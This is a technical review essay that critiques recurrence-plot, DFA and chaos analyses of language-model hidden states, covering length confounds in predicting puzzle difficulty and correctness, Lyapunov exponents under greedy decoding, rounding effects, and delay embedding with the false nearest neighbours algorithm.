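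Series length affects DFA even without overlapping windows. *On the scaling ranges of detrended fluctuation analysis* (Grech and Mazur, 2012) found that the range of box sizes over which the method works changes in proportion to series length. *A maximum likelihood based technique for validating detrended fluctuation analysis (ML-DFA)* (2013) warns that setting the largest box at a tenth of the data may cause confusion when series differ in length. *Comparison of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (2008) found in simulations that DFA underestimated the exponent for series of fewer than 100 points. Any trace shorter than 1,635 tokens has fewer than 100 windows.

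Pham and colleagues do not report their box sizes, so the size of these effects is unknown. Non-overlapping windows would remove the artificial memory but leave only ten points for a trace of 1,500 tokens, too few for DFA. A better control is to shuffle the hidden states in blocks of 15 tokens, apply the same overlapping windows, and compare the exponents. Only the part of the exponent that disappears after shuffling could reflect memory across blocks.

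The threshold may also make the measures depend on trace length. Pham and colleagues do not specify whether they chose the closest 10% of pairs within each window or over the whole trace. If they used the whole trace, the recurrence rate inside the windows can depend on the trace's length. In the extreme case of a trajectory that drifts steadily, the closest pairs are always the ones nearest in time, so the 10% quota would fill about three quarters of each window in a 1,500-token trace and all of each window in a 3,000-token trace. Real trajectories also return to earlier states, so the effect would be smaller, but it would still change DET and LAM.

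The standard deviation of DET, the most important feature, depends less on the number of windows. Because the windows overlap, the values in a short series vary too little, so for the memoryless trace the standard deviation would be about 5% too low with 91 windows and 2% too low with 191. A bias this small is unlikely to explain the feature's importance, although a threshold set over the whole trace could increase the bias.

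The results for correctness also suggest that the windowed features contain information about trace length. Length predicts correctness with 85.58% accuracy. The whole-trace features, which have no slopes or exponents, reach 55.03%, barely better than guessing, while the windowed features reach 85.00%. Changes over the course of a trace might explain the improvement, but so might the length information in the windowed features. Shuffling one feature at a time would not reveal this information if several features contain it, because it would still be available from the others.

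### Grid size and difficulty

A ZebraLogic prompt includes the puzzle's grid size, so predicting size from hidden states is interesting only as a stand-in for predicting difficulty. Grid size also affects much besides difficulty. The standard prompt gives the number of houses, lists every attribute with its values, and specifies an answer format with a separate block for each house. A trace about a 5×2 puzzle therefore has a different vocabulary and layout from one about a 2×5 puzzle.

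The layout of a trace could by itself change the recurrence measures. Suppose a model repeatedly goes through the houses in order and writes 20 tokens about each. With two houses, it returns to the same point in the list after 40 tokens, so a 150-token window can contain a diagonal of up to 110 points. With five houses, it returns after 100 tokens, and the diagonal can have at most 50 points. Switching between such lists and ordinary prose would also make DET vary from window to window, the pattern that Pham and colleagues attribute to complexity.

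The 4×3 and 5×2 puzzles are about equally difficult. Their search spaces differ by only 4%, and the model solved 22.5% of one and 21.0% of the other. A classifier that used only difficulty would often confuse them, so one that reliably tells them apart must be using something else, such as the number of houses.

A stronger test would keep the size fixed and vary the difficulty. Lin and colleagues measured difficulty both by search space and by how many contradictions forced Z3, a constraint solver, to backtrack. They ran it 32 times on each puzzle, and the counts can differ between puzzles of the same size. An analyst could use the existing traces to test whether DET varies more on the 4×3 puzzles that cause more contradictions.

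Other puzzle sets allow further controls. *MultiZebraLogic* (Bruun and Smart, 2025) includes puzzles with 14 types of clue and eight types of red herrings, which are clues that give no useful information. These can make a puzzle harder without adding houses or attributes. *Lexical Recall or Logical Reasoning* (Beyer and Reed) separates wording from logical difficulty. One part of its benchmark disguises the wording of two well-known puzzles, and the other has new puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of difficulty. If DET changed with the disguise but not with the difficulty, it would depend on wording rather than logical difficulty.

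Until someone runs such tests, we can conclude from the grid-size result only that the way recurrence changes over a trace probably contains information about the puzzle that the trace's length alone does not. We don't yet know whether that information concerns difficulty, layout or vocabulary.

### Predicting correct answers

Grid size alone is enough to achieve much of the 85% accuracy in predicting correctness. A rule that predicts a correct answer for the five sizes the model usually solves, and an incorrect answer for the other four, is right on 2,800 of the 3,600 traces, or 77.8%. Length and windowed recurrence improve on this rule by only seven or eight percentage points.

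Trace length identifies grid size only 29% of the time, so it doesn't predict correctness through size alone. A model may also keep writing after it has gone wrong. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) compared answers to the same question from ten reasoning models and found that longer traces were less often correct. The share of steps in abandoned lines of reasoning predicted correctness even better. Removing a failed branch from an incorrect trace substantially raised accuracy, which suggests that failed attempts can cause errors in later steps.

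Length is also a strong baseline outside logic puzzles. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting false statements and found that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors.

A limit on trace length can make length look even more informative. Pham and colleagues cut traces off at 32,000 tokens. If the model was still reasoning at that point, the trace has no final answer, so its length alone identifies the failure. Kirin found a severe case on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems. With a limit of 224 new tokens, 60.6% of answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that the program could read were correct. Many of the original errors were unfinished answers. Reporting results separately for traces that end on their own would show how much the limit affects the results.

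Kirin also tested whether hidden states predict correctness beyond the difficulty of the question. It used Ouro-RLTT, a looped model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. Kirin trained a probe, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, on the first 48 tokens of reasoning about synthetic logic questions, excluding answers that had already stated a conclusion. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its tokens. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance is 0.5.

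On 1,164 further questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the hidden states. Adding the hidden states raised AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no gain. Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question to hold difficulty constant. The probe scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. A fine-tuned language model that read the same tokens did about as well, so the text also contained much of the information.

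The data from Pham and colleagues would support a similar comparison because they include ten traces for each puzzle. For each puzzle with both correct and incorrect traces, an analyst could check whether DET or LAM differs between the two groups, then repeat the check on correct-incorrect pairs with traces of similar length.

### What hidden states add in other studies

In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) ran the kind of combined test that the puzzle study lacks, but they used hidden states instead of recurrence measures. They first built a baseline from everything they could obtain without looking inside the model, including the prompt, the answer, its length and format, token scores and agreement between repeated answers. They then added a prediction from the hidden states and measured the change in AUROC.

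Both tasks were about cybersecurity. In one, the model recalled the official identifier of a weakness or an attack technique, and in the other it answered multiple-choice questions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, adding hidden states raised the baseline's score by 0.004 on the recall task. On the multiple-choice task they raised it by 0.039, even when the baseline included the full response. Hidden states alone predicted better on the recall task, but they added less there because the baseline was already close to perfect. A high score for hidden states alone is therefore a poor indicator of how much they add to a baseline, and the same may be true of recurrence features.

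No replication of the puzzle experiment appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the closest later studies differ in their questions or measures. Jaca and colleagues used recurrence plots to look for chaos, not to predict puzzle size or correctness. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* compares correct and incorrect traces, but measures how much the hidden states change between tokens and layers. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* cites Pham and colleagues, but studies models that reason in hidden vectors without writing text. Its trajectories have only six steps each, which leaves almost no room for recurrence lines.

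Public data could make a partial replication easier. Gjølbye and colleagues released an archive of about 3 TB that includes traces from the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on logical satisfiability problems, along with measures of difficulty. Because the archive keeps only every tenth hidden state, a 150-token window contains just 15 points, and a diagonal of three points spans more than 20 tokens instead of three. The archive could be used to test whether slower recurrence patterns predict difficulty after correcting for length, but repeating the original token-level analysis would require new traces.

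## Recurrence across layers and the claim of chaos

Jaca and colleagues argue that a language model's hidden states behave like a chaotic system, in which a tiny difference at the start can lead to a very different path. They ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 28-layer model, with greedy decoding and a context window of 3,096 tokens. The prompts asked for long explanations, such as a review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel.

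### First-layer and last-layer plots

With the recurrence rate fixed at 3%, plots of the first layer looked close to random: most points were isolated, and there were few diagonals. Plots of the last layer, at 3% or 5%, had many short diagonals of varying length. They also had blocks, which often ended where the topic changed, and stripes in list-like text. Jaca and colleagues compare these plots to a plot of the Lorenz system, which also has short, uneven diagonals.

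The fixed recurrence rate may make the first layer look more random than it is. At that layer, only repeated tokens are truly close. If they made up 1% of all pairs, a 3% recurrence rate would make two thirds of the dots pairs of different tokens. The distances between different tokens are almost equal, so the choice of which pairs to include would be close to random.

The short diagonals in the last layer also have several possible causes. If 3% of the points in a 1,000-token trace were recurrent at random, each side of the main diagonal would contain about 420 diagonals of two points and 13 of three. Repeated phrases and grammatical patterns would add more. Jaca and colleagues judged the plots by eye, without computing determinism (DET) or comparing them with surrogate data. Shuffling the states would show how many diagonals chance produces. Plots of text sampled at a temperature of 0.6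 would be another useful control. Sampling is random, so if those plots have the same short diagonals, the diagonals are not evidence of deterministic chaos.

### The Lyapunov exponent and the perturbation test

Suppose two paths start a distance δ(0) apart and are δ(t) apart after t steps. The largest Lyapunov exponent is the long-run growth rate of a very small difference:

λ = lim_{t→∞} lim_{δ(0)→0} (1/t) ln(δ(t)/δ(0))

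If λ is 0.1, the distance doubles about every seven steps. If λ is negative, small differences die out. The inner limit matters because the exponent describes only differences that are still tiny after t steps. *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical Systems using Persistent Homology* (2026) describes the usual way to estimate λ, which is to plot the logarithm of the distance against time and fit a straight line. For hidden states, the fit has to stop early because the distance soon levels off.

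To test for sensitivity, Jaca and colleagues added a random perturbation of size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens before the first layer. They generated text from differently perturbed copies of the same prompt and measured the cosine distance between the resulting trajectories.

In about 90% of the pairs, both runs produced the same tokens at first. The distance between their hidden states stayed small and sometimes shrank, which gave a negative exponent. Once the runs produced different tokens, the distance jumped and then levelled off. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so the paper proposes another measure, the first-divergence time, which is the number of tokens until the two runs first differ. These times varied widely.

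The separation looked smoother with sentence vectors than with hidden states. The two texts are identical until their first different token, so this smoothness is not evidence of gradual divergence.

### Attention and amplification

Self-attention is the only part of a transformer that carries information from one position in the text to a later one. To test its role, Jaca and colleagues limited how many recent tokens each token could attend to.

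| Attention window | What happened to the two runs |
|---|---|
| One token | They never diverged |
| Very small | They diverged almost immediately |
| Intermediate | They never diverged |
| Large | They diverged consistently, but later |

With a window of one token, the perturbation cannot spread. With a very small window, the perturbed prompt dominates the first few choices. An intermediate window contains enough shared context to outweigh the perturbation at first, and the prompt then leaves the window.

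In standard sliding-window attention with a window of w tokens, each layer can carry information forward by at most w − 1 tokens. Across 28 layers with a window of 16, information can therefore travel up to 420 tokens. Once both runs have generated the same tokens for more than 420 steps, everything that determines the next token is the same in both, so they can never separate.

Jaca and colleagues also computed Jacobians, matrices of derivatives that describe how each part of the network changes a small perturbation. Both self-attention and the feed-forward network could stretch some perturbations at every layer. Normalisation counteracted this stretching. Residual connections, which add each part's input to its output, carried the perturbation forward. Overall, a perturbation grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. The layer-level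 results also held in Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters.

### The case for chaos

The case for chaos rests on these results taken together. Greedy decoding makes the process deterministic, and normalisation keeps it bounded. Perturbations too small to change the topic still change the text. The network could plausibly produce chaos as textbook chaotic systems do, by stretching small differences and then folding the path back into a limited region. The attention-window test goes beyond correlation, because changing the window changed whether the runs diverged.

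The sudden jumps do not rule out chaos either. When a system has discrete outputs, a difference can grow without showing in the text until it is large enough to change a token. The pattern held for several distance measures and for sentence vectors, and the paper's dimension estimates also suggest structured motion in the last layer. Jaca and colleagues cautiously present their results as evidence that chaos is possible and that the model operates near the edge of chaos.

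### Why small differences do not compound

The main problem with this case is that a tiny difference cannot keep growing from one token to the next under greedy decoding. As long as both runs choose the same tokens, each new token enters the first layer as exactly the same vector. The perturbation can reach that token only through attention to earlier positions, which also moves information up a layer. Any route from the prompt to a last-layer state therefore passes through at most 28 layers, however many tokens lie between them.

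Each layer may stretch the perturbation, but the number of layers limits the total growth. An infinitesimal perturbation never changes a token unless two candidates are exactly tied, so by the strict definition λ cannot be positive. This agrees with the negative exponents before the jump. The Jacobian results show that differences can grow as they pass through the layers, but not that they keep growing as the text gets longer.

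The jumps may instead come from near-ties, where the top two candidates for the next token have almost equal scores. If near-ties occur at random, the chance that a perturbation changes a token at any step is proportional to the perturbation's size. Halving the perturbation would then double the average first-divergence time, for example from 200 tokens to 400. In a chaotic system with λ = 0.1, halving the perturbation would add only (ln 2)/0.1, or about 7 steps. Measuring first-divergence times over a wide range of perturbation sizes would distinguish these explanations, but the sizes in the main test differ by only a factor of two.

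In some systems, tiny differences die out but larger ones spread. *Stable chaos* (2009) describes temporary irregular behaviour in systems with a negative Lyapunov exponent, where differences of finite size drive the motion. This may describe greedy decoding better than ordinary chaos does, because a changed token is a difference of finite size. The recurrence plots cannot distinguish the two, since both can produce short diagonals.

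### Feeding back continuous vectors

Small differences can compound if the model feeds back a continuous vector instead of a chosen token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied such a process in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. After a fixed prompt, the model reads one vector x_t. The next vector is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by the model's probabilities:

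x_{t+1} = Σ_k p_k(x_t) e_k

Here e_k is the embedding of token k and p_k is its probability at a chosen temperature. The vector x_t is the full state of this system, and any small difference in it re-enters the first layer at every step.

Jones classified a setting as chaotic if λ was above 0.001 and the path did not repeat with a period of 32 steps or fewer. Changing the temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models. Adding a fixed vector to the hidden states widened the range of chaotic settings and produced chaos in models with 70 billion parameters or more. In two random samples from a small model, 319 of 384 settings classified as chaotic had not settled into a cycle after 100,000 steps.

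This is much stronger evidence of chaos than the recurrence plots, but it concerns a different process. As the temperature approaches zero, that process becomes greedy decoding with a memory of one token, so it must eventually repeat. Jones does not claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic.

The study also illustrates why stretching at individual steps does not establish chaos. In one eight-step cycle, every step stretched differences in some direction, by a factor of between 1.2 and 21. But over the whole cycle, differences shrank in every direction, because later steps squeezed what earlier ones had stretched. Estimating λ therefore requires following a difference through many steps.

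Chaotic states can produce repetitive text. Jones found 182 chaotic cases along one series of settings. In 65 of them, the most probable token followed an exact cycle for all 2,000 steps while the probabilities kept changing. A check based only on the text would have classified these cases as periodic.

Two earlier studies also reported chaos, but neither followed ordinary text generation from token to token. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025) found an exponent of 0.196 in a language model with 96 million parameters. Like Jones's system, the model passes a continuous state through the same operation many times, in this case self-attention. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) measured a "quasi-Lyapunov exponent" across the 40 layers of a Qwen model and concluded that language models are chaotic systems. Because the measurement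 runs across layers, it describes amplification within one forward pass, not long-run behaviour.

### Rounding errors and effects of the test

Rounding errors can look like sensitivity to initial conditions. Jaca and colleagues used FP16, a 16-bit format in which each operation can introduce a relative error of about 0.05%, according to *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026). They chose perturbations they considered large enough to stand out from rounding noise. In the middle layers, the size of the difference was almost exactly proportional to that of the original perturbation, which suggests that rounding did not dominate there. However, rounding may still have contributed to the eventual token changes.

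Those changes depend on near-ties between token scores, where rounding matters most. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted an input until two tokens had nearly equal scores, then varied it by at most 10⁻⁸ in each of two directions. In a grid of such inputs, about 16% of neighbouring points differed in which token scored higher. They also found that rounding inflated one estimate of the model's sensitivity to more than 900, although the true maximum was 615. Averaging 100 runs with small amounts of added noise lowered the estimate to about 600.

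Jones shows that the result of a test for chaos depends on the numerical format. In 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the program grouped its calculations caused 190 of 192 chaotic paths to separate, while 182 of 192 periodic paths stayed together. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format than FP16, almost all paths of both kinds separated within one or two steps, so separation at low precision is weak evidence of chaos.

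Noise can bias an estimated Lyapunov exponent in either direction. *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical Systems using Persistent Homology* found that adding 2.5% noise to pairs of trajectories substantially lowered the estimate. Rounding noise can instead raise it. A common method resets the two trajectories to a small distance ε apart after every step. If each trajectory has rounding noise of relative size σ, Jones estimates that this method returns roughly the larger of the true exponent λ and ln(√2σ/ε). With noise ten times as large as ε, even a stable system would appear to have an exponent of 2.65. The true exponent does not depend on ε, so repeating the measurement with different values of ε can expose the error.

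The way text generation works also guarantees part of the result. A program normally never rewrites a token, so once two runs differ, the difference stays in their contexts. In *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) changed a token during ordinary generation in 32 trials on each of three small Pythia models, and the difference never disappeared. A lasting difference between two texts after a token change therefore provides little evidence about a particular model.

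Vera Zúñiga recommends changing the model while keeping the test fixed, then doing the reverse. In a separate procedure that repeatedly replaced tokens arranged in a ring, the growth rate of differences depended on window size in the same way across 19 models, so that relationship came from the procedure. But with the procedure fixed, the growth rate changed from −0.02 to 0.19 between steps 256 and 1,000 of one model's training, so the rate also depended on the model. A similar control for the perturbation test would use a model with the same architecture and random weights. If that model showed the same delayed jumps, they would not be a sign of learned reasoning.

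### Does greedy decoding have to repeat?

Another objection to the claim of chaos is that greedy decoding must eventually repeat if the model's input is limited to a fixed number of recent tokens. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the window holds L, there are V^L possible full windows, so at least two of any V^L + 1 successive windows must be identical. Greedy decoding always chooses the same next token for the same window, so the text after the second occurrence repeats the text after the first. Pakniyat (2026), a paper that applies control theory to language models, gives this result for models that discard their oldest tokens. The result assumes that the computation is reproducible.

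Strictly, this eventual repetition rules out chaos, because a chaotic path never settles into a cycle. But with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and a window of 3,096, there are about 10^16,042 possible windows, so a loop may not appear within any realistic length of text. A computer simulation of the Lorenz system also has a finite number of possible states and must eventually repeat, yet it is still useful for studying chaos. The practical question is whether irregular behaviour lasts much longer than the trace.

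The argument also fails for a trace that ends before the context window is full. Until then, each new token makes the context longer, so the full state cannot match any earlier one. With an unlimited context, a model could count 1, 2, 3 and so on without ever repeating itself, but a fixed window can hold only finitely many different sequences, so its contents would eventually repeat.

A growing context does not always prevent cycles. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) analyses idealised transformers that can distinguish only a finite number of inputs. Their output either ends or eventually repeats, because after some point the next token depends only on the previous one. Limited precision may therefore cause repetition even with the full context.

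Sampling also removes the guarantee, because a model that returns to the same window can continue differently. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each step shifts the window by one token and that only the newest token is random. If the model gives each token in a loop a probability of 0.999, it will leave the loop after about 1,000 tokens on average.

Sampling also changes how to test for sensitivity. Two runs can differ even when their prompts are identical, so a difference alone does not show that a perturbation had any effect. The runs therefore need to use the same random numbers, as in Vera Zúñiga's ring experiments. Any difference then comes from the perturbation, provided the computation is otherwise reproducible.

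## Delay embedding and false nearest neighbours

A recurrence plot of single hidden states can show the model returning to an earlier state when it has not, because each hidden state is only part of the model's full state. Physicists have the same problem when they can measure only one or two of a system's variables. They usually address it with delay embedding, which stacks several successive measurements into one vector and uses that vector in place of the unmeasured full state.

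### How the past replaces missing variables

A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows its position but not whether it is moving left or right. A second photograph taken a moment later reveals the direction. The two positions give as much information as a position and a velocity, which together make up the pendulum's full state.

In general, suppose a system moves from state x_i to state x_{i+1} = T(x_i), and an observer can record only one number, h_i = h(x_i), at each step. A delay vector with embedding dimension k is

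y_i = (h_i, h_{i+1}, …, h_{i+k−1}).

In 1981 Floris Takens proved that, for a typical system and a typical measurement, delay vectors identify the state uniquely if k > 2m, where m is the dimension of the space of possible states. His theorem assumes that this space is bounded and smooth, and that the rule T is smooth and reversible. *A Time-Series Foundation Model by Universal Delay Embedding* (2025), which builds a forecasting model on the theorem, states these conditions formally.

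Many systems settle onto a small part of the space, called an attractor, whose box-counting dimension d can be a fraction. Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli extended the theorem in 1991, and their version requires only k > 2d. Śpiewak's *On the Convergence of the False Nearest Neighbours Algorithm* (2026) compares the two results.

The factor of two comes from counting equations. Two different states have the same delay vector only if all k of their measurements agree, which gives k equations. A pair of states has 2m free coordinates. If k is greater than 2m, there are more equations than unknowns, and typically no pair satisfies them all. For the same reason, a curve drawn on paper often crosses itself, while a curve in three-dimensional space hardly ever does.

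The word "typical" excludes measurements that miss part of the state however long one records them, the simplest being a constant. *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* (2026) also excludes measurements with misleading symmetries. In the Lorenz system, for example, the three equations stay the same if x and y both change sign. The variable z therefore follows the same course on both wings of the attractor, and an observer cannot work out which wing the system is on from any number of past z values.

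Consecutive samples from a smooth system are almost equal, so stacking them adds little information. Analysts therefore leave a gap between the stacked measurements. *Spinning charged test particle dynamics around a Schwarzschild black hole* (2026) describes the usual way to choose this gap and the embedding dimension before a recurrence analysis. The gap is the time lag at which mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one value reduces uncertainty about a later one, reaches its first clear minimum. The false nearest neighbours algorithm then gives the embedding dimension.

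### The algorithm

The dimension of a real system is rarely known in advance, so analysts have to estimate k from the data. Kennel, Brown and Abarbanel introduced the false nearest neighbours algorithm for this purpose in 1992. If k is too small, the delay vectors fold the trajectory onto itself, and states that are far apart appear close together. These false neighbours usually give themselves away at the next measurement. In the version that Śpiewak analyses, the steps are:

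1. Choose two tolerances, R_tol and A_tol, and a small acceptable share p of false neighbours. Start with k = 1.
2. Form the delay vectors y_i.
3. For each y_i, find the nearest other delay vector, y_j.
4. Compute the difference between the next measurements, Δ = |h_{i+k} − h_{j+k}|. The neighbour is false if Δ/‖y_i − y_j‖ > R_tol or Δ/s > A_tol, where s is the standard deviation of the whole series.
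5. If the share of points with a false neighbour is below p, return k. Otherwise, add 1 to k and go back to step 2.

The first tolerance catches vectors that start close together and then separate sharply. The second is for sparse data, where even the nearest neighbour may be far away. The distance ‖y_i − y_j‖ is then so large that the first ratio stays small even if the vectors separate sharply.

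As an example, take the sequence 1, 2, 3, 2, repeated many times.

| k | Delay vector | Next value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 or 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | 3 |
| 2 | (2, 3) | 2 |
| 2 | (3, 2) | 1 |
| 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |

With k = 1, the value 2 has two successors. Each 2 has many neighbours at distance 0, and half of them have the other successor. Dividing the successors' difference of 2 by a distance of 0 gives infinity, which exceeds any R_tol. If the program picks at random among equally near neighbours, about half of the 2s, or a quarter of all points, have a false neighbour. With k = 2, each delay vector has only one successor, so no false neighbours remain and the algorithm returns k = 2.

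The choice of k also changes the recurrence plot. With k = 1 and exact matching, 3/8 of the entries in a long plot are recurrent, and a third of these pair a 2 on the way up with a 2 on the way down. These false returns complete lines perpendicular to the main diagonal, as if the system were retracing its path backwards. They also lower determinism (DET) to about 2/3 when the minimum line length is two points. With k = 2, the false returns disappear and DET is 1.

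The 1991 theorem implies that k = 1 is enough for a typical measurement of this cycle, because a cycle of four states has dimension zero. The measurement here is not typical, because it gives the same value to two different states. Changing one of the 2s in each cycle to 2.001 would give every value a unique successor, but measurement noise of 0.01 would hide that difference, and the analyst would still need k = 2.

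### What Śpiewak proved

For more than thirty years, the algorithm rested on experience and simulations. Śpiewak's theorems are apparently the first rigorous results on what it returns. They describe what happens as a noise-free series becomes infinitely long, for a typical measurement:

- If k is greater than the dimension of the whole space of states, the share of false neighbours tends to zero, provided that R_tol is large enough.
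- If k is smaller than the dimension of the system's invariant measure, the share tends to one for any tolerances, provided that the system is sufficiently chaotic.

The invariant measure describes how often a trajectory visits each region in the long run. Its dimension, written dim μ, can be a fraction. For a sufficiently chaotic system, the algorithm therefore returns a k with

dim μ ≤ k ≤ m + 1,

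where m is again the dimension of the space of states. If the attractor has zero volume, the upper limit falls to m.

For the Lorenz system, the older theorems ask for many more measurements than analysts find they need.

| Basis for choosing k | Condition | Resulting k |
|---|---|---|
| Takens | k > 2 × 3 | 7 |
| Sauer, Yorke and Casdagli | k > 2 × 2.06 | 5 |
| False nearest neighbours in practice | share of false neighbours drops to zero | 3 |
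| Śpiewak | zero-volume attractor in three dimensions | at most 3 |

Proving that the algorithm returns exactly 3 would require showing that the Lorenz measure has dimension greater than 2. Simulations give a dimension of about 2.06, but nobody seems to have proved that it exceeds 2. Śpiewak gets an exact answer, k = 2, for the Hénon map, a two-variable system, at a certain set of chaotic parameter values. Nobody knows whether that set includes the values Hénon used, so for those only the upper limit of 2 is established.

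A k of 3 works for the Lorenz system because Takens' theorem guarantees more than most analyses need, namely that no two states have the same delay vector. A newer, probabilistic theory allows states to share delay vectors as long as a trajectory has zero probability of landing on such a state. For a given state, only the other state is then free to vary, so k only has to exceed the dimension, not twice the dimension. Under this weaker condition, predictions based on similar past delay vectors still converge to the correct values.

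The second theorem requires chaos, which matters for reasoning traces. Śpiewak gives the example of a system that never moves. All its delay vectors are identical and have the same successor, so the algorithm returns 1 however many dimensions the system has. Similarly, if a language model is in an exact loop, the k that the algorithm returns would describe the loop rather than the model.

The theorems do not cover how long a series has to be, how to set the tolerances for a finite series, or the effects of noise. Suppose the test is run with R_tol = 15 and A_tol = 2 on 1,000 independent random numbers from a normal distribution. At k = 10, the nearest delay vector is usually more than one standard deviation away, so the first ratio almost never reaches 15 and only the second tolerance has any effect. Two independent values differ by more than two standard deviations about 16% of the time,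 so the share of false neighbours levels off at about 16%. An analyst who accepts up to 20% false neighbours would therefore assign a finite embedding dimension to pure noise.

### Delay embeddings inside transformers

A transformer receives a stretch of past inputs at every step, so it could learn to build something like a delay vector. In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) tested this idea as a possible explanation of how language models infer unstated meaning from text. Instead of text, they gave one-layer transformers noisy values of x from the Lorenz system and trained them to predict the next one. They also trained state-space models, which carry a running summary of the past, on the same task, then tried to recover the unseen variables y and z from each network's internal vectors.

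Even before training, the state-space models' vectors contained much more information about y and z than the transformers' vectors did, but the gap gradually narrowed during training. Networks whose vectors allowed better recovery of y and z also tended to predict x better (correlation 0.76). Ostrow and colleagues also illustrate how noise distorts the reconstructed attractor when the number of delays, k, is too small, and how the attractor folds into extra dimensions and becomes harder to model when k is too large.

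In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems*, Duthé, Evangelou and colleagues (2025) examined how many past values a transformer needs to model a dynamical system. One of their systems was a pair of masses connected by springs, whose state has four variables, two positions and two velocities. When a one-layer transformer received both positions, three time steps were enough for it to reproduce the system's two vibration frequencies. When it received only one position, three were not enough but four were. Takens' condition would require nine, but four measurements are typically enough to determine the four variables of a linear system like this one.

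The second example was the Van der Pol oscillator, which has two variables, position and velocity. Given both variables, a plain feed-forward network that received only the current state predicted about as well as the transformer. Given only position, a transformer with five past positions did much better than the plain network. Each position occurs at two phases of the oscillator's repeating cycle. The transformer assigned two internal values to the same position, so its next layers could distinguish the phases.

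These networks were very small and learned from physical simulations, many with only a few variables. The experiments make it plausible that a language model's hidden state already summarises some of the past, but they cannot show how much, which depends on the model and the layer.

### What is a language model's full state?

A language model's weights are fixed, so apart from rounding errors, the tokens in the context determine every hidden state. The text is therefore the full state, with no unseen variable like the pendulum's velocity. If the model can read at most L tokens, a delay vector of the last L tokens is always enough. Delay embedding is useful only if a much shorter history is also enough.

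In *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, Du and Tanaka-Ishii define the full state differently, as the probability distribution over all future token sequences. Under this definition, two differently worded contexts are in the same state if every continuation is as likely after one as after the other. This is closer to what recurrence analysis needs, because a return to the same point in an argument could count as a recurrence even if the wording is new. Nobody can compute this distribution, so Du and Tanaka-Ishii use next-token probabilities as a partial measurement of it.

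The last-layer hidden state is also a partial measurement, because with greedy decoding it determines the next token but not the next hidden state. Jaca and colleagues therefore compare language models to delay systems, in which the next step depends on a stretch of the past.

Takens' theorem does not apply directly to either kind of measurement. While the context is growing, no full state recurs, so there is no long-run pattern of visits to which Śpiewak's theorems could apply. Once the context window is full, the model drops the oldest token at each step. Two windows that differ only in that token can then become identical, so the update rule is not reversible. Choosing a token is also a discontinuous step.

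Sampling adds a further difficulty, because a longer history doesn't make a random choice predictable. This remains true even though, as *Data-driven reconstruction of dynamical systems using Takens' Theorem* notes, versions of the theorem cover systems with random forcing. Suppose a model repeatedly reaches equivalent states, where it picks one token with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. Two visits are then followed by different tokens 18% of the time, whatever the value of k. The algorithm could count many of these pairs as false neighbours and keep increasing k, although no information about the past is missing.

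Reasoning traces are also short for this kind of analysis. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026), which used false nearest neighbours to prepare recordings of faces for recurrence analysis, cites a minimum of 1,000 samples. Many traces are longer, but the number of samples needed grows quickly with the dimension. If N points are spread evenly over a region of dimension d, the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is about N^(−1/d) of the region's width. With 10,000 points, this is about 1% for the Lorenz attractor but 24% for a dimension of 6.5, roughly what Du and Tanaka-Ishii estimated for encyclopedia articles. Reducing the distance to 1% in that case would take about ten trillion tokens.

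### Single numbers or whole vectors

To build a delay embedding for a language model, an analyst can reduce each token to a single number or keep the whole hidden-state vector. The number could be the probability of the chosen token or the hidden state's position along one direction. The algorithm runs without changes on a single number per token, but that number may miss most of what the model is doing. For example, the probability of the chosen token can stay close to 1 throughout a long stretch of predictable text.

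A whole hidden state may need stacking even though it has thousands of coordinates. If the model's states effectively had seven dimensions, any 15 coordinates would be enough without stacking, provided the hidden state were a typical function of those states. But hidden states are not typical functions of the context. Before the first layer, they usually identify only the token, so comparing stacks of k hidden states amounts to comparing runs of k tokens. An analyst has to test whether later layers add enough context to make stacking unnecessary.

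Stacking whole vectors is cheaper than it sounds. A stack of 16 hidden states with 1,536 coordinates has 24,576 numbers, but the program does not have to build it. If d(i,j) is the Euclidean distance between hidden states i and j, the distance between two stacks satisfies

d_k(i,j)² = Σ_{s=0}^{k−1} d(i+s, j+s)².

The program only has to add up squared distances along the diagonals of the table it already has.

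The same formula shows why stacking raises DET even in random data. Neighbouring stacks share all but one of their vectors, so if one pair of stacks is close, the next pair is likely to be too. Suppose two stacks of four count as close only if all four pairs of entries are close. For independent random data with a recurrence rate of 10% and a minimum line length of three, stacking raises the DET expected by chance from 2.8% to about 59%. As with averaged windows, the analyst therefore has to shuffle before stacking.

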